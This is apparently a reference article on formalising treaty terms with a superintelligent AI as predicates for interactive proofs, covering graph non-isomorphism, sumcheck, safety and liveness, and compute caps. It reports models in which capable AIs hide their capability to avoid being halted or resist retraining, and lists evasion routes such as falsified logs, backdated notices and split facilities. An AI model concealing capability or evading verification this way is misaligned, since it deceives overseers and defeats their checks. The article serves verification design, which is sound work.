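# Which Terms of an Agreement Between Humans and a Superintelligent AI Can Be Stated as Formal Predicates

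## Interactive proofs and a specimen agreement

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful, untrusted party convinces a much weaker one that a precise statement is true. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, and some writers on AI safety have since proposed it as a way for people to check the claims of a machine far more capable than they are. It could be used in an agreement that required a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far outperforms people at nearly every task, to show humans that it was keeping the terms. A proof can show this only for a term that has been written as a formal predicate, which is a statement that a fixed rule makes true or false of given data, without further judgement. "Total computation in March was below the cap" looks like a good candidate, while "No human came to harm" does not, for reasons that take some work to state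 exactly.

### Agreements between humans and AI

Most writing on such agreements starts from the fear of conflict. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat humans and AI systems with goals of their own as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would gain from peace. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals has reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. They propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and bring suits, so that a long run of small, profitable trades becomes worth more to both sides than a war. They do not think a contract could secure the peace directly, because if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, no one would be left to bring a suit.

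*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) adds reasons why a bargain that benefits both sides may still fail. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret its inner workings, and an AI whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI of roughly human power, because he thinks models of strategic conflict do not apply when one side is as weak as ants are against people.

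Proposals for actual deals also focus on terms that can be verified. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a "dealmaking agenda" in which misaligned AIs that cannot seize control promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term. Humans pay them afterwards if they can verify that the AIs complied. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues for preferring deals that the parties can verifiably complete in the near term. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead outlines a draft treaty in which states agree to prevent the training of any superintelligence, so the AI is not a party to it.

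A superintelligent counterparty makes all of this harder. In the bargaining model in Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI that does not care about people leaves them only as much as their leverage can secure. That leverage comes from what the AI would lose if humans stopped cooperating and from the damage they could do to it in a conflict. If the AI could produce 90 per cent of its output without human help and would lose nothing in a conflict, it would concede at most a tenth of the available resources. Mohseni concludes that, while people can still halt the move to stronger systems, they should build devices that commit the AI to future terms, but warns that the AI may later be able to outthink the enforcement of those devices.

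The same model gives a reason not to rely on what the AI reveals about itself. If humans would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, such AIs are not too common, and an AI loses less by hiding its capability than it expects to gain by continuing to operate, then all highly capable AIs hide their capability in every equilibrium Mohseni considers, including those that wish people well. Humans therefore can't rely on the AI's word, and by assumption they can't redo its work. They need a check that works however skilfully the AI lies.

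### How an interactive proof works

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, retells a textbook example that needs no mathematics. A verifier cannot tell red from green. A prover tells her that her two wallets differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, brings them out and asks him which is red. If the colours differ and he can see them, he always answers consistently. If the wallets are the same colour, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. After enough right answers, the verifier has good grounds to believe him, although she still cannot see any difference.

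The general definition goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, with a similar one by Babai. In the form that *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives it, the claim concerns a string, which is any finite sequence of symbols and may encode a graph, a log file or a program. A language L is a set of strings, and the prover claims that a particular string x belongs to L. The prover has unlimited time and memory. The verifier may toss coins and has to finish in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

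- Completeness: if x is in L, the verifier accepts an honest prover with high probability.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

Textbooks often require the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least two-thirds and false ones with probability at most one-third. The exact figures matter little because the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the exchange.

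The standard worked case is graph non-isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if someone can renumber the points of one so that it becomes the other. A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can simply hand over the renumbering, and the verifier checks it line by line. The opposite claim is awkward. Nobody can go through all the renumberings, since a graph of 100 points has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ of them, and when *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) set out the problem, no one knew of a short written certificate that would serve instead. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an exchange that does the job:

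1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and, according to the result, picks graph G₁ or graph G₂.
2. She renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover answers 1 or 2, naming the graph from which H came.
4. She accepts the round if the answer matches her coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is a renumbered copy of exactly one of them, so a prover with enough computing power can find out which and pass every round. If they are isomorphic, random renumberings of G₁ and G₂ produce any given H with the same probability. H then carries no information about the coin, and the prover, as *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) puts it, can only guess "regardless of its unlimited power". The verifier repeats the round with a fresh coin flip each time and accepts only if every answer is right. A prover that falsely claims the graphs are not isomorphic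 has one chance in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of being accepted after 20 rounds, and less than one in 10³⁰ after 100.

That figure is a probability over the verifier's coin tosses, not the prior probability that the graphs are isomorphic. It holds only if the prover cannot predict the coins, and Carlson notes that a prover might exploit a weakness in a pseudo-random number generator. In this protocol the coins must also stay secret, which seems hard for people facing a superintelligence. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* reports a result by Goldwasser and Sipser that helps a little. They showed that protocols in which the verifier tosses coins openly can prove just as much as those with secret coins, though the open coins must still be unpredictable before they are tossed.

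Interactive proofs can handle much more than graph non-isomorphism. PSPACE is the class of all languages that a computer can decide using memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes. IP is the class of all languages that have an interactive proof. Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, so a weak checker can verify any answer that a computer with polynomial memory and unlimited time could work out. A single prover cannot prove anything outside PSPACE in this way, because anyone who knows the verifier's procedure can compute the prover's best strategy in polynomial space.

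The technique behind the theorem reduces a claim that is hard to check to one that is easy to check, in such a way that a false claim almost always stays false. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial P in 100 variables, summed over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1, gives the total K. The verifier cannot add up so many terms, so she asks the prover for the polynomial g(X) obtained by leaving the first variable free and summing over the other 99. She checks that g(0) + g(1) = K, picks a random number r, fixes the first variable at r, and asks the prover to show that the remaining sum equals g(r). If K was false, the prover had to send a false g to pass the check, and two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. The random r will almost always leave the prover defending another false total, with one variable fewer. After 100 rounds no variables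 remain, and the verifier checks the last total by computing P herself at a single point. If she works modulo a prime close to 2⁶¹ and P has degree at most 50 in each variable, she accepts a false K with probability at most about 100 × 50 / 2⁶¹, or two in a thousand trillion.

Neither argument assumes any limit on the prover's computing power, because no amount of computation lets a cheating prover predict the verifier's next coin flip. This makes interactive proofs attractive to anyone who expects to face a much stronger mind. Some related protocols lack this property. *State of the Art Report* (2023) defines an argument system as sound only against a prover that runs in polynomial time. Its security depends on some problem being too hard for the cheating prover, which is an uncomfortable assumption when that prover is a superintelligence.

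### What the verifier learns

When the exchange ends, the verifier knows only that a string has a defined property. If one of the wallets has a scratch, a prover as colour-blind as the verifier can pass every round, because the test establishes only that he can tell the wallets apart. The difference in colour is her interpretation. In the last step of the summing protocol, the verifier has to evaluate P at a random point herself, so she needs a fixed formula for P, and nobody has such a formula for "harm".

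Carlson's paper tries to apply interactive proofs to artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people in all areas. Humans would prove the first generation safe, and each generation would then prove its successor safe. Carlson writes that this requires identifying a property of the AI, finding a proof method for it, and representing the property in a form that suits the method. One suggested representation assigns a prime number to each axiom and rule in the system that controls the AI's behaviour. If an axiom requiring consent gets 5 and a rule of inference gets 11, a behaviour that follows from them gets their product, 55, and the verifier can test whether that number is divisible by 5.

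The division is easy, but whoever wrote the axiom and encoded the act has already settled what counts as consent and whether a given act corresponds to the number 55. Carlson acknowledges that the chain of proofs from one generation to the next is only a weak proof, because the field "lacks a precise definition of 'safety'" and axioms for particular ethics cannot at present be described precisely in general. Where no precise description exists, Carlson falls back on testing the control system against published lists of dangerous scenarios, which may lower the risk but does not prove safety. The main difficulty is therefore translating the words into formal terms, and the proof technique contributes little to that.

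### The specimen agreement

The agreement below is this reference's own illustration. No one has proposed it or signed it.

1. The AI's computation in any 30-day window stays under a stated cap.
2. The AI does not reduce the sunlight reaching Earth below a stated figure.
3. The AI builds nothing on an agreed list.
4. The AI builds no system more capable than the present one.
5. The AI does not interfere in human government.
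6. The AI gives notice of any new facility within 72 hours.
7. The AI harms no human.
8. The AI respects human autonomy.

The clauses follow the worries in the literature. Mohseni points out that an AI can leave people worse off without war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, and clauses 1 and 2 limit what it may take. Clause 3 would cover the weapons Goldstein fears, including chemical and biological ones. Clause 4 addresses his point about shifting power; he recommends a cap on gains in AI capability. Clause 6 gives the human side some of the information it would otherwise lack. Clause 7 is the one most people would write first. Clauses 5 and 8 matter if people want more than food and energy, and in particular if they want to remain able to correct the AI, which Mohseni models separately from consumption.

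All eight clauses are easy to understand, but none is precise enough for a verifier to check. Even clause 1 needs a unit of computation and a rule for whose computation counts. The clauses also differ logically, since some are conditions on a single recorded history and others on sets of possible histories. A few may be checkable only by a proof that consults human judges along the way.

Proofs have two further limits that good drafting will not remove. A proof does not show that its input data are true of the world. The AI could give a flawless proof that its construction log contains no forbidden item even if the log omits an entire workshop. A proof also does not bind future conduct, so an AI that proves on Monday that it kept the cap for the past 30 days can still break it on Tuesday.

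## What makes a term a formal predicate

To turn a clause of the specimen agreement into a formal predicate, the parties have to settle four things.

- They agree a rule for every atom. An atom is the smallest statement in the predicate, such as "the AI reported facility f at hour t", and the rule must give true or false from the data alone.
- They bound every quantifier, that is, every "for all" and "there is". Each must run over a finite set that the parties can list, such as the entries in a log.
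- They fix a time horizon, with a first and a last moment.
- They keep the whole statement within reach of the proof system. With a single prover that means a statement in PSPACE, and in practice one that the prover can afford to prove.

Contracts for software agents already state terms as formal predicates on a small scale. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Each condition compares entries in a record, for instance the sum committed so far with 2,000. The hotel condition covers all bookings made so far, which form a finite list. No formula settles whether a hotel suits a family, so at signing the parties appoint an expert, which may be a particular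 AI model with a particular prompt, and agree that its recorded rating counts as the truth. Checking a hotel then means looking up its rating.

### Clause 6 from English to formula

Clause 6 requires the AI to give notice of any new facility within 72 hours. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) formalizes comparable requirements from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It represents a system's history as a log of timestamped events and states rules about the log in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language that has "for all", "always" and "eventually" and can attach time limits to the last two. One rule is that a person must have consented to a purpose before an application uses their data for it. The paper also requires a documented meaning for every event, precise enough that engineers record what lawyers would expect them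 to record. Clause 6 needs two kinds of event, the start of a facility and the notice of it, and defining them is most of the work of formalizing the clause.

Defining "facility" by purpose, such as "a plant for making robots", reintroduces judgement, because someone has to decide what a half-finished building is for. A physical threshold avoids this, such as any structure covering more than 1,000 square metres for which no human authority issued a permit. But the AI could then build a hundred sheds of 900 square metres side by side. To prevent that, the parties can divide the Earth's surface into squares of one square kilometre and apply the threshold to the total area of unpermitted structures in each. The AI could still build one shed per square, but a hundred sheds would have to be spread over a hundred square kilometres. The squares also bound the quantifier, since f now ranges over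 about 510 million of them. They don't cover orbit or the Moon, so the parties would need a separate list for those.

English doesn't fix when building begins either. The AI might buy land, clear it, pour concrete and switch on the power, with weeks between steps. Suppose the parties run a published program on satellite images to measure the built area in each square. If a satellite passes once a day, they know the start only to within 24 hours, a third of the notice period. They can date the start from the last image below the threshold, which is strict on the AI, or from the first image above it, which gives the AI up to a day more.

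The choice of clock also matters, because an AI that timestamps its own notices can backdate them. Hublet and colleagues assume a reference clock for the program that monitors the log, and Ciliberto and colleagues write deadlines in terms of an agreed timescale. *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking* (2020) describes a ledger that records when a person consented and when a company processed or shared the data. For clause 6, the simplest rule is that a notice takes effect when a receiver run by humans logs it. A notice that never arrives does not count, so the AI bears the risk of a failed connection.

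The formula also needs an end. If the record covers hours 0 to T, the notice period for a start at hour T − 10 has not run out, so the formula can cover only starts up to hour T − 72, and the next proof has to pick up at hour T − 71. With F for the set of squares, clause 6 becomes:

For every f in F and every hour t from 0 to T − 72: if begins(f, t), then notice(f, u) for some hour u from t to t + 72.

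In temporal notation, the condition on each square is ALWAYS[0, T − 72] (begins(f) → EVENTUALLY[0, 72] notice(f)).

The AI could still satisfy this version by sending notice of all 510 million squares every three days, and the humans would not learn where it was building. To prevent this, the parties can add the converse condition, that the AI gives notice of a square only if building began there in the preceding 72 hours.

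*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) shows how to turn a formula of this kind into the arithmetic that proof systems handle. "True" becomes 0 and "false" becomes any positive number. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides, "and" becomes addition, "or" becomes multiplication, and "for all" becomes a sum over the entries of a table. Suppose the table for clause 6 lists, for each start, its hour s, the hour n of the notice, and a number d of hours to spare, which the prover fills in. The notice was in time if n + d = s + 72 and d is not negative. A start at hour 100 with a notice at hour 150 has 22 hours to spare and contributes (150 + 22 − 100 − 72)² = 0. A start at hour 200 with a notice at hour 283 is 11 hours late. If the prover enters d = 0, the entry contributes 11² = 121, and if it enters −11, the check for negative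 numbers adds 1. No contribution is negative, so none can cancel another, and the prover can make the total 0 exactly when every notice was in time.

The summing protocol can check a total like this one, but it needs a table of known length, which is why the quantifiers must be bounded. Gabbay's own certificates use cryptographic proof systems, so their soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions. He also warns that a valid certificate does not show that the specification was the right one.

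### States, histories and alternatives

Clause 6 concerns a history. Other terms concern a single moment, a comparison of several possible histories, or what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Proving each kind of term takes different evidence.

A condition on a single state is the easiest to check because one reliable reading is enough. Ciliberto and colleagues build their contracts entirely from such conditions. Each contract defines a region of allowed states, and any state outside it is a breach. They handle history by including it in the state. If the state includes the amount of computation the AI used in the past 30 days, checking clause 1 means comparing that number with the cap at every moment.

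Computer scientists still use the definitions that *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave for conditions on a whole trace. The paper models an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one infinite continuation that lies in P.

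A safety property rules out some bad event that nothing can undo. Clause 3's ban on listed constructions has this form. A record that runs up to the forbidden construction proves a breach, but proving compliance requires a complete record of the period.

Without its 72-hour limit, clause 6 would be a liveness property of the kind Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to": every start eventually leads to a notice. An AI that had built 500 facilities in ten years and reported none would not have broken that rule, because it might still report them all later. Observers of a finite part of a trace can falsify a safety property but never a liveness property (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç 2023, *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*). A log could not prove compliance either, because the AI might start another facility after the log ends, so proving compliance would require a proof about the AI's own program.

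Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound", and that a guarantee without a bound is often not acceptable. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, points out that a requirement to respond within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, which he attributes to the implicit assumption that time keeps moving. Under the bounded version of clause 6, if building starts at hour 100 and hour 173 arrives without a notice, no later event can repair the breach. If the clock stops at hour 171, the breach never occurs, which is one more reason not to let the AI control the clock.

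Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in Q but not in P. The executions in both Q and L are exactly those in P, and L is a liveness property. A drafter can use this to split a clause. Suppose a clause requires the AI to keep a new site shut until inspectors have visited, and also requires that the visit take place. The safety part is that the site never opens before a visit, and a log can show a breach of it. The liveness part is that a visit eventually happens, and a log can show a breach of this only if the drafter adds a deadline.

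Clause 5 can be read as requiring that the AI's private goals make no difference to what voters see. On this reading, checking the clause requires comparing runs in which the goals differ, but a log records only one run. The clause is then a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs, and the verifier needs the AI's program or a set of comparable runs.

Clause 7 requires a causal model that even the program cannot supply. A harmed person is usually someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the verifier must compare the actual world with one in which the AI acted differently or did not exist. The verb "reduce" in Clause 2 raises the same problem to a lesser degree, because a volcano can also dim the sunlight at ground level.

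### No truth conditions, no algorithm, no data

People who object that a term "cannot be formalised" may have one of three different failures in mind, each with its own remedy.

A term may have no agreed truth conditions. Two people with the same complete record of everything the AI did could still disagree about whether it respected human autonomy, as clause 8 requires. More ordinary rules can also be too imprecise. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues) reports that traffic rules are rarely as detailed as an engineer would expect, which makes it nearly impossible to monitor self-driving cars formally. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) discusses the GDPR rule that companies may hold only the personal data necessary for their purpose, and suggests that software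 may be able to enforce some aspects of it. For such terms, the parties have to agree on a precise substitute or appoint a judge.

A term can be exact and still undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. An example is the rule "the AI runs no program that will ever send a message to an address on this list". The parties can define every word of this rule, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it complies just from its text. One remedy is to add a time limit, such as a trillion steps, because anyone can then check a program by simulating it for that long.

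Another option is to permit only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour, up to some maximum length. Whether a given text is a valid proof is decidable even when the original question is not. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on this. Their conditions need not be decidable, because the system that controls the agent's actions only checks proofs that the agent supplies. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose secure hardware that works the same way for drones, robots and chips, and note that a checker for the Metamath proof language takes only 300 lines of Python. The drawback is that the rule also forbids harmless programs for which nobody has found a proof.

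The third failure is a lack of data, as with the workshop that the AI left out of its construction log. The formula for clause 6 is exact and a computer can evaluate it, but an underground factory may not appear in any satellite image, and then the start of its construction is missing from the record. Secure logs do not solve this. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records, makes later changes detectable but assumes that the original entries are honest.

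Better coverage also takes more work to check. Daily images of 510 million squares give about 186 billion readings a year. The summing protocol could handle a sum of that length in 38 rounds, but the verifier must finish by evaluating a polynomial at a random point, and for a table of observations the result depends on every entry. The human side must therefore either read the whole table once or rely on a cryptographic commitment, a short code that locks in the table's contents. Using a commitment means assuming again that some problem is too hard for the AI.

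The parties can decide whether missing data counts against the AI or against the humans. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent sees only part of the state and must prove that its action keeps the contract in every state compatible with what it sees. Humans could apply a similar rule to a treaty and accept a claim only if it holds in every world that fits their own data. The AI then could not prove that it had kept clause 6 until the sensors were good enough to rule out hidden factories. But the scheme can block actions that lack a proof only because the agent must act through tools that the system controls, and a superintelligence with its own factories could act without those tools.

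### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same boundary as the four requirements. It proposes "proof-carrying output", in which an AI returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof. A named authority publishes a decidable predicate φ, and an input x and output y comply exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on the output, the user records a commitment to the query, specification, output, proof and checker version in an append-only ledger, with a trusted timestamp. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and cannot later deny what the decision was based on.

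The scheme covers two kinds of predicate. One is decidable first-order logic with bounded quantification, which includes the formula for clause 6. The other is signal temporal logic over a finite horizon, which suits quantities that vary continuously. Its atoms compare a measured signal with a number, and its operators carry time intervals, given here in days. If s is the sunlight reaching Earth and m is the stated figure, then clause 2, leaving aside the word "reduce", becomes G[0, T] (s ≥ m), where G means "at every moment in the interval". A softer version, G[0, T − 10] F[0, 10] (s ≥ m), where F means "at some moment in the interval", allows the sunlight to dip as long as it recovers within ten days. A complete record of T days is enough to decide whether either formula holds. Drafters can also find contradictory clauses before anyone signs by checking whether any signal could satisfy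 a set of formulas. *STLSat* (2026) presents an improved method for that check.

Avni and colleagues demonstrate the scheme in three areas and implement it in signal temporal logic and in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The first area is tax computation, where the amount must follow from the taxpayer's documents under published rules. Tax law suits this treatment because its complexity lies mainly in layered conditions and few of its rules depend on the order of events, as Hublet and colleagues note. The second is compliance by autonomous vehicles, whose speeds and distances are well suited to signal temporal logic. The third is transparency in recommendations, where a proof of φ-compliance can establish that a recommendation fits the published rule but not that the rule serves the customer. In each area an authority can write the rule down beforehand, so the studies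 give little evidence about terms such as "harm".

Avni and colleagues' scheme excludes free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the specification. Clause 8 is currently free-form prose, and the hidden factory is a problem with the authenticity of inputs. Blanket notices satisfied the first formula for clause 6 because the formula specified the clause incorrectly, so no checker would have rejected them.

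### The part that a treaty supplies

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller setting for such proofs, in which AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee has three parts. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, by a formal proof or by a bound on the probability of failure. The paper uses "safety" for any important requirement, not just Alpern and Schneider's class of safety properties.

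A treaty term supplies the specification and an interactive proof can do the verifier's job, but the parties still need a world model. The formula for clause 6 refers to readings from satellite images, and someone has to show that a real factory would change those readings. The parties can negotiate the size of a map square, but not whether a buried factory shows up in an image. The AI is probably best placed to build an accurate model, but people have good reason to distrust one it built. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have a model that people can interpret and inspect. Where the model must cover human behaviour, they suggest that it allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification against each.

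More ambitious specifications need more detailed world models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every context. Clause 6 belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express. A rule against harming people would need formal definitions of harm and causation. Proposals for both exist, but Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases in which people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. They say that even a narrower rule, such as a ban on harmful advice from a chatbot, would need a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts.

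They also give a simple way to calculate how much an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proven for those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a ten-year agreement with one step a day, n is 3,650. An error rate of one in 100,000 a day gives a guarantee of about 96 per cent, and a rate of one in 1,000 gives less than 3 per cent. The summing protocol's chance of error is negligible by comparison, so nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the model, and better sensors would add more assurance than extra rounds of proof.

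## Caps on compute, energy and other resources

A cap is the easiest kind of term to write as a formal predicate because it compares a total with a number. The total is a sum over a finite list of meter readings, and comparing it with the cap takes no expert judgment. A cap is also a safety property, and because no reading can be negative, the human side can prove a breach from part of the record. If three of fifty sites have together used more than the whole allowance, readings from the other 47 can't change the result. The AI needs readings from all fifty to prove compliance.

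Clause 1 of the specimen agreement sets a 30-day window, but the parties still have to choose a unit, decide which computation counts, agree on how to add it up, and allow for measurement error. Each of these choices can change whether the same conduct complies.

### Unit and boundary

Drafters of compute limits usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of numbers that a chip stores in a fixed format, such as 16 or 32 bits. More bits give more precision but need more circuitry, so the count depends on how the drafters account for the format.

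Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), from the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would ban training runs above the same figure, but it counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act tell companies to count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

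Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²³ 32-bit operations. The run is within Miotti's limit, and the Commission's method also gives a count of 8 × 10²³. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, converting in proportion to the number of bits gives 1.6 × 10²⁴, which makes the run illegal. If the developer switches to 8-bit numbers, the count under that draft falls to 8 × 10²³, while Miotti's definition, read literally, gives a count of zero.

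Deciding which computation to count is harder. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission asks companies to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it should count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one. The Commission warns that these exclusions may change as technology evolves.

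The If Anyone Builds It draft requires any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform up to 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would reach the draft's separate limit on further training of an existing model, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days. The draft still bans such runs on sets of chips too small to require monitoring. It also forbids states to split up chips "to evade this requirement", but whether a state has broken this rule depends on its purpose, which a register of chips does not record.

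Clause 1 is safer if its boundary includes every AI chip on Earth by default, except those in facilities that the humans list as their own. Nobody then has to decide whether a given computation is "the AI's", which would be hard if the AI runs as thousands of copies, rents machines and writes programs that write other programs.

### The window, and what truck drivers show about it

Even a limit stated in hours can be read in several ways. EU Regulation 561/2006 limits the driving time of truck and bus drivers, and software enforces it using data from tachographs, devices that record when a vehicle moves. Article 6.1 limits daily driving time to nine hours but allows drivers to extend it to at most ten hours "not more than twice during the week".

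Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, point out that, taken literally, the rule's second sentence contradicts its first. They restate the rule as two conditions that must both hold: daily driving never exceeds ten hours, and it exceeds nine at most twice a week. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, write the same rule in two lines of Gallina, the language of the Rocq proof checker. The difficulty is in the definitions those two lines rely on, including one that decides whether a list of driving times is a proper week.

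The regulation defines a week as running from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday, but "daily" driving time as the driving between one daily rest and the next, which need not fit into a calendar day. Guintchev and colleagues also ask what happens if timekeepers remove a second from a Sunday, so that the clock never reaches 24.00. Taken literally, the definition would make that week last until the following Sunday. A programmer would surely ignore this reading, although the regulation gives programmers no authority to choose between readings.

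A more serious problem is that a shift from Sunday night to Monday morning can count towards either week. Suppose a driver has used both extensions in the first week and then drives nine and a half hours across midnight on Sunday. The shift is legal if it counts towards the second week. But if the driver extends two more shifts later in the second week, one of the three must be illegal, so nobody can tell on Monday whether the Sunday shift was legal.

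The regulation treats weekly rests similarly. In an example from Jespersen and colleagues, a 48-hour rest spans the boundary between two weeks and a 72-hour rest spans the next boundary. A sensible procedure assigns each rest to the earlier of its two weeks, because that week would otherwise have none. The last week then has no rest, and the driver gets a fine for the week in which they rested most. Jespersen and colleagues also show that the rules on making up for shortened rests can make a history illegal as a whole but legal if either the first or the last week is removed. Any number of weeks can lie between those two, but companies need to keep tachograph records for only a year.

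Both problems come from treating a shift or a rest as a single block that has to belong to one week. Computation is easier to divide. If each hour's use counts towards that hour, a five-week training run doesn't have to be assigned to a single month. A cap on calendar months would still let an AI with enough chips use January's allowance on 31 January and February's on 1 February, which is twice the monthly cap in two days. A sliding window that ends at every hour would count both days together, so the second day's work would breach the cap.

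### Adding up, and allowing for error

Arms control has long dealt with quantities that inspectors cannot count directly. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The parties therefore agreed to count each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Forty B-52s counted as 40 warheads, although they could carry about 800 nuclear cruise missiles in total. Both sides knew that this rule did not measure destructive power accurately, but they could verify the number of bombers.

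One of the European Commission's two methods for estimating compute multiplies the number of chips N by the seconds of use L, the peak speed H and the average utilisation U, so that C = N · L · H · U. In its worked example, an image generator took 200,000 hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which gives about 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. The first three factors can be counted, but the fourth is an estimate, and a utilisation of 40 per cent would cut the total by a fifth. The parties can copy New START and set U to 1, so that an idle chip counts as though it were running at peak speed. The total then overstates the AI's computation, but nobody has to estimate utilisation. The If Anyone Builds It draft similarly counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

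The European Commission accepts a company's best estimate of a model's training compute if it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model honestly reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities. Only reported figures below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ rule this out. A treaty can count the uncertainty against the AI by multiplying the reported total by one plus the margin of error before comparing it with the cap.

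*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for a cap on large training runs alone, which is harder to verify than Clause 1's cap on all computation. A data centre records what its chips did, lets inspectors check part of the record, and then argues that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden run. For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors have confirmed 97 per cent, the other 21,600 hours amount to at most about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. The difficult step is confirming what the chips were doing when their owner wants to deceive inspectors. Clause 1 avoids that step, but it restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work.

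### Clause 1 in full

With these choices, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP chosen purely for illustration, clause 1 reads as follows.

- Unit: one 16-bit operation, or its equivalent in proportion to the number of bits, at the chip's peak rate in a published table.
- Boundary: every AI chip on Earth, busy, idle or broken, except in facilities on the humans' list, until inspectors certify its destruction.
- Hourly reading: c(t) is the sum, over all chip types, of the number of chips in hour t × peak operations per second × 3,600.
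- Condition: for every hour t from 720 to T, 1.05 × (c(t − 719) + … + c(t)) ≤ 10²⁷.

Before the 5 per cent margin is applied, the cap equals the peak output of about 390,000 H100s. A year of 8,760 hours contains 8,041 complete 720-hour windows, but the verifier does not have to sum each one separately. The prover can supply a rolling total S(t), and the verifier checks that S(t) = S(t − 1) + c(t) − c(t − 720), where c(t) is the compute used in hour t. Proofs for later periods have to carry over the previous 719 hours, or the AI could exceed the cap undetected in a window that spans two periods.

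### Checking a total without adding it up

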